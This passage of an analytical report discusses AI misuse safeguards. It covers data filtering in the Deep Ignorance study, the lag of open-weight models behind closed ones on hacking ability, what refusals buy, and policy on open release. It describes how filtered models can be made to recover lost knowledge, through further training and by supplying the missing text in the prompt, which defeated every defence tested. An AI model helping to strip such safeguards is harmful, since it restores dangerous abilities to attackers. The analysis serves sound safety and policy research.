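Data filtering has worked better in biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without dual-use biology. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a gentler version, a second program read the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Even with that step, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

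To measure what the models had lost, the researchers asked them biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. They removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. In a second version of the test, the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
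|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Weapons-related biology, answers judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filtered model did no better than chance on the second test, yet its general ability hardly changed. The first test is less clear, because the filtered model still scored above 25%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which could explain that score.

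#### How long the ignorance lasts

Someone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words, of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after training. This result is more encouraging than the protein-model experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, in which further training restored the lost performance.

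But 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good training material would be a greater obstacle. The biology data set and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Material on hacking is much easier to find, because security researchers publish a great deal about software flaws. Retraining a model as large as K3.1 Pro would take a lot of hardware, but an attacker would have little reason to try, because the model already solves 81% of the tasks.

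#### When the user supplies the missing text

Filtering fails when the user puts the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's processing of a dangerous subject, stopped models from using the supplied text. But no defence the researchers tested held up when someone both supplied the text and trained the model further.

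O'Brien and colleagues play down this weakness when a search tool supplies the text, because people could use the same tool themselves. This repeats the availability argument, which leaves out the value of help with understanding. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices who could search the web still got nearly all the difficult biology questions wrong. However, a model that knows little biology is less likely to explain a difficult paper well.

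The same weakness may explain Moonshot's modest result. In its test, the model received the source code and a hint, so it needed to reason about the program more than to remember facts about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking falls between the two. Some attacks depend on obscure facts, but much of the skill is understanding code, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model's ability to program.

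The comparison has limits. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as K3.1 Pro, and answered questions instead of carrying out long tasks. The study also filtered all the training data, whereas Moonshot started from an existing model. *Deep Ignorance* gives developers a reason to filter biology data early, but it doesn't show that the same method would make a large model harmless.

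### How far behind are the open models?

The availability argument used to be that a refusal is pointless because the facts are in a library, but now it is that an open model will soon give the same help. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) applies this newer argument to the debate over who should have access to Anthropic's strongest hacking model. Uren interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer reserve such hacking abilities for people with good intentions.

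How soon open models catch up with closed ones depends on what one measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and counts the days since a public closed model first reached it. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

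The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives an estimate made for Epoch AI in October, before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro.

| Measurement | Subject | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer attacks | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Computer attacks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | K3.1 Pro | 3 |
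| AISI, December 2026 | Computer attacks | K3.1 Pro | About 5, from June to November |

These measurements use different tests, so they don't show a trend. AISI's own figures are easier to compare. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and thinks the gap has broadly held since then. All the figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but companies may have had the same ability privately for some time before then.

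### What a refusal buys

If a closed model refuses to help with an attack and an open model can give the same help five months later, the refusal delays the attack by five months. The delay helps only if defenders use the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders who have the model repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month. If an equally capable open model appears after three months, attackers will find 512 flaws with it, compared with 262 if it appears after six. But if defenders repair only 2% a month, a six-month delay will achieve little, because 886 flaws will remain.

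This advantage can last even though each delay is temporary. As long as open models stay five months behind, defenders have a five-month head start on every new ability.

Real repairs are often slow. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so publishing it can increase the danger until users install it. The information was already public, and the model supplied the skill needed to exploit it. A head start of several months is ample for a browser that updates itself, if its developers send out fixes promptly, but much less useful to a factory whose machines run old software that nobody maintains.

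Defenders can also have more flaws than they can repair. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in autumn 2026. Lambert thinks reports of strain among the specialists who respond to attacks are a sign that the system is working, because more people are trying to repair the internet. But he expects the rapid rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. An overworked repair team would benefit from more time, but it would also need more people.

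The human body can't be patched like software, so a delay in biology has to serve other purposes, such as giving governments time to tighten controls on materials. The new US rules on synthetic DNA, for example, don't take full effect until October 2027.

#### The burden on honest users

The main objection is that refusals mostly affect honest users. A criminal can switch to an open model without permission and may also save money. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro is less capable. A bank is worse off if its approved models refuse its security team's questions, while the attacker only has to use a somewhat weaker model.

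This objection is right about tasks that open models already do well. Refusing to explain a well-known flaw may still stop a casual user who won't bother to switch to an open model, but it won't stop an organised group. The case for refusal is stronger for abilities that only the newest closed models have, because attackers have no equal substitute. A sensible company would therefore review its cybersecurity filters whenever a strong open model appears, and drop those that no longer protect anyone. It should be slower to drop filters on weapons that could kill thousands of people, because stopping even a few impatient attackers could save many lives.

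The value of delay also depends on whom the closed model refuses. If it refuses defenders as well as attackers, defenders can't use the head start. Companies can avoid this by giving verified security teams fuller access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining such access with data filtering. A company could train a closed model without the dangerous knowledge, then let trusted users connect it to a database that contains that knowledge. The model's ability to use supplied text is a weakness when anyone can download the model, but it helps here because the company controls the database.

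### The case for open release

Under verified access, a company still decides who counts as a defender. Using an open-weight model requires no such permission, which matters to a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own programs, including old ones that rarely get a security review, and that powerful abilities should spread gradually.

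AISI lists other benefits of open models, although it also warns about the risks. An organisation can run an open model without sending its data to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular task. It doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw the model. Researchers can also study the weights directly, which some safety research requires. *Deep Ignorance* depended on this kind of access, and its models are public so that others can examine the effects of filtering.

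These are substantial benefits, but they don't all require the newest model. A hospital can keep its data private with a six-month-old model, but defenders need the newest abilities to find flaws before attackers do. For models with exceptional hacking skill, a reasonable compromise would be to give defenders early access and publish the weights some months later. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own service 12 days before it released the weights, which is too short for most organisations to repair anything.

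### Chinese and American open models

Governments may also care who makes open models. Moonshot is already under pressure from Washington, and in July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin. The US government could go further by barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and supporting American ones instead.

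A ban could be a reasonable precaution against depending on software from a rival country, but it wouldn't stop misuse, because criminals would ignore it. It could also widen the gap between attackers and defenders. A power company that couldn't use K3.1 Pro to inspect its systems would need a closed model that would answer its questions, or an American open model of similar quality. Ergo was about three months behind K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure.

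Building better American models would help with that problem. But models that only matched the Chinese ones would add little to what attackers can already download, and models that surpassed them would shorten the head start that closed models give defenders. American developers, like Chinese ones, can't recall weights after publishing them.

China's government has more influence over the length of that head start, because the leading open models come from Chinese companies. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites the risk to critical infrastructure and core government systems. If the final rules treat publishing a model's weights as an export, Chinese developers may have to remove more training material than Moonshot did, or keep the models that are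 best at hacking closed.
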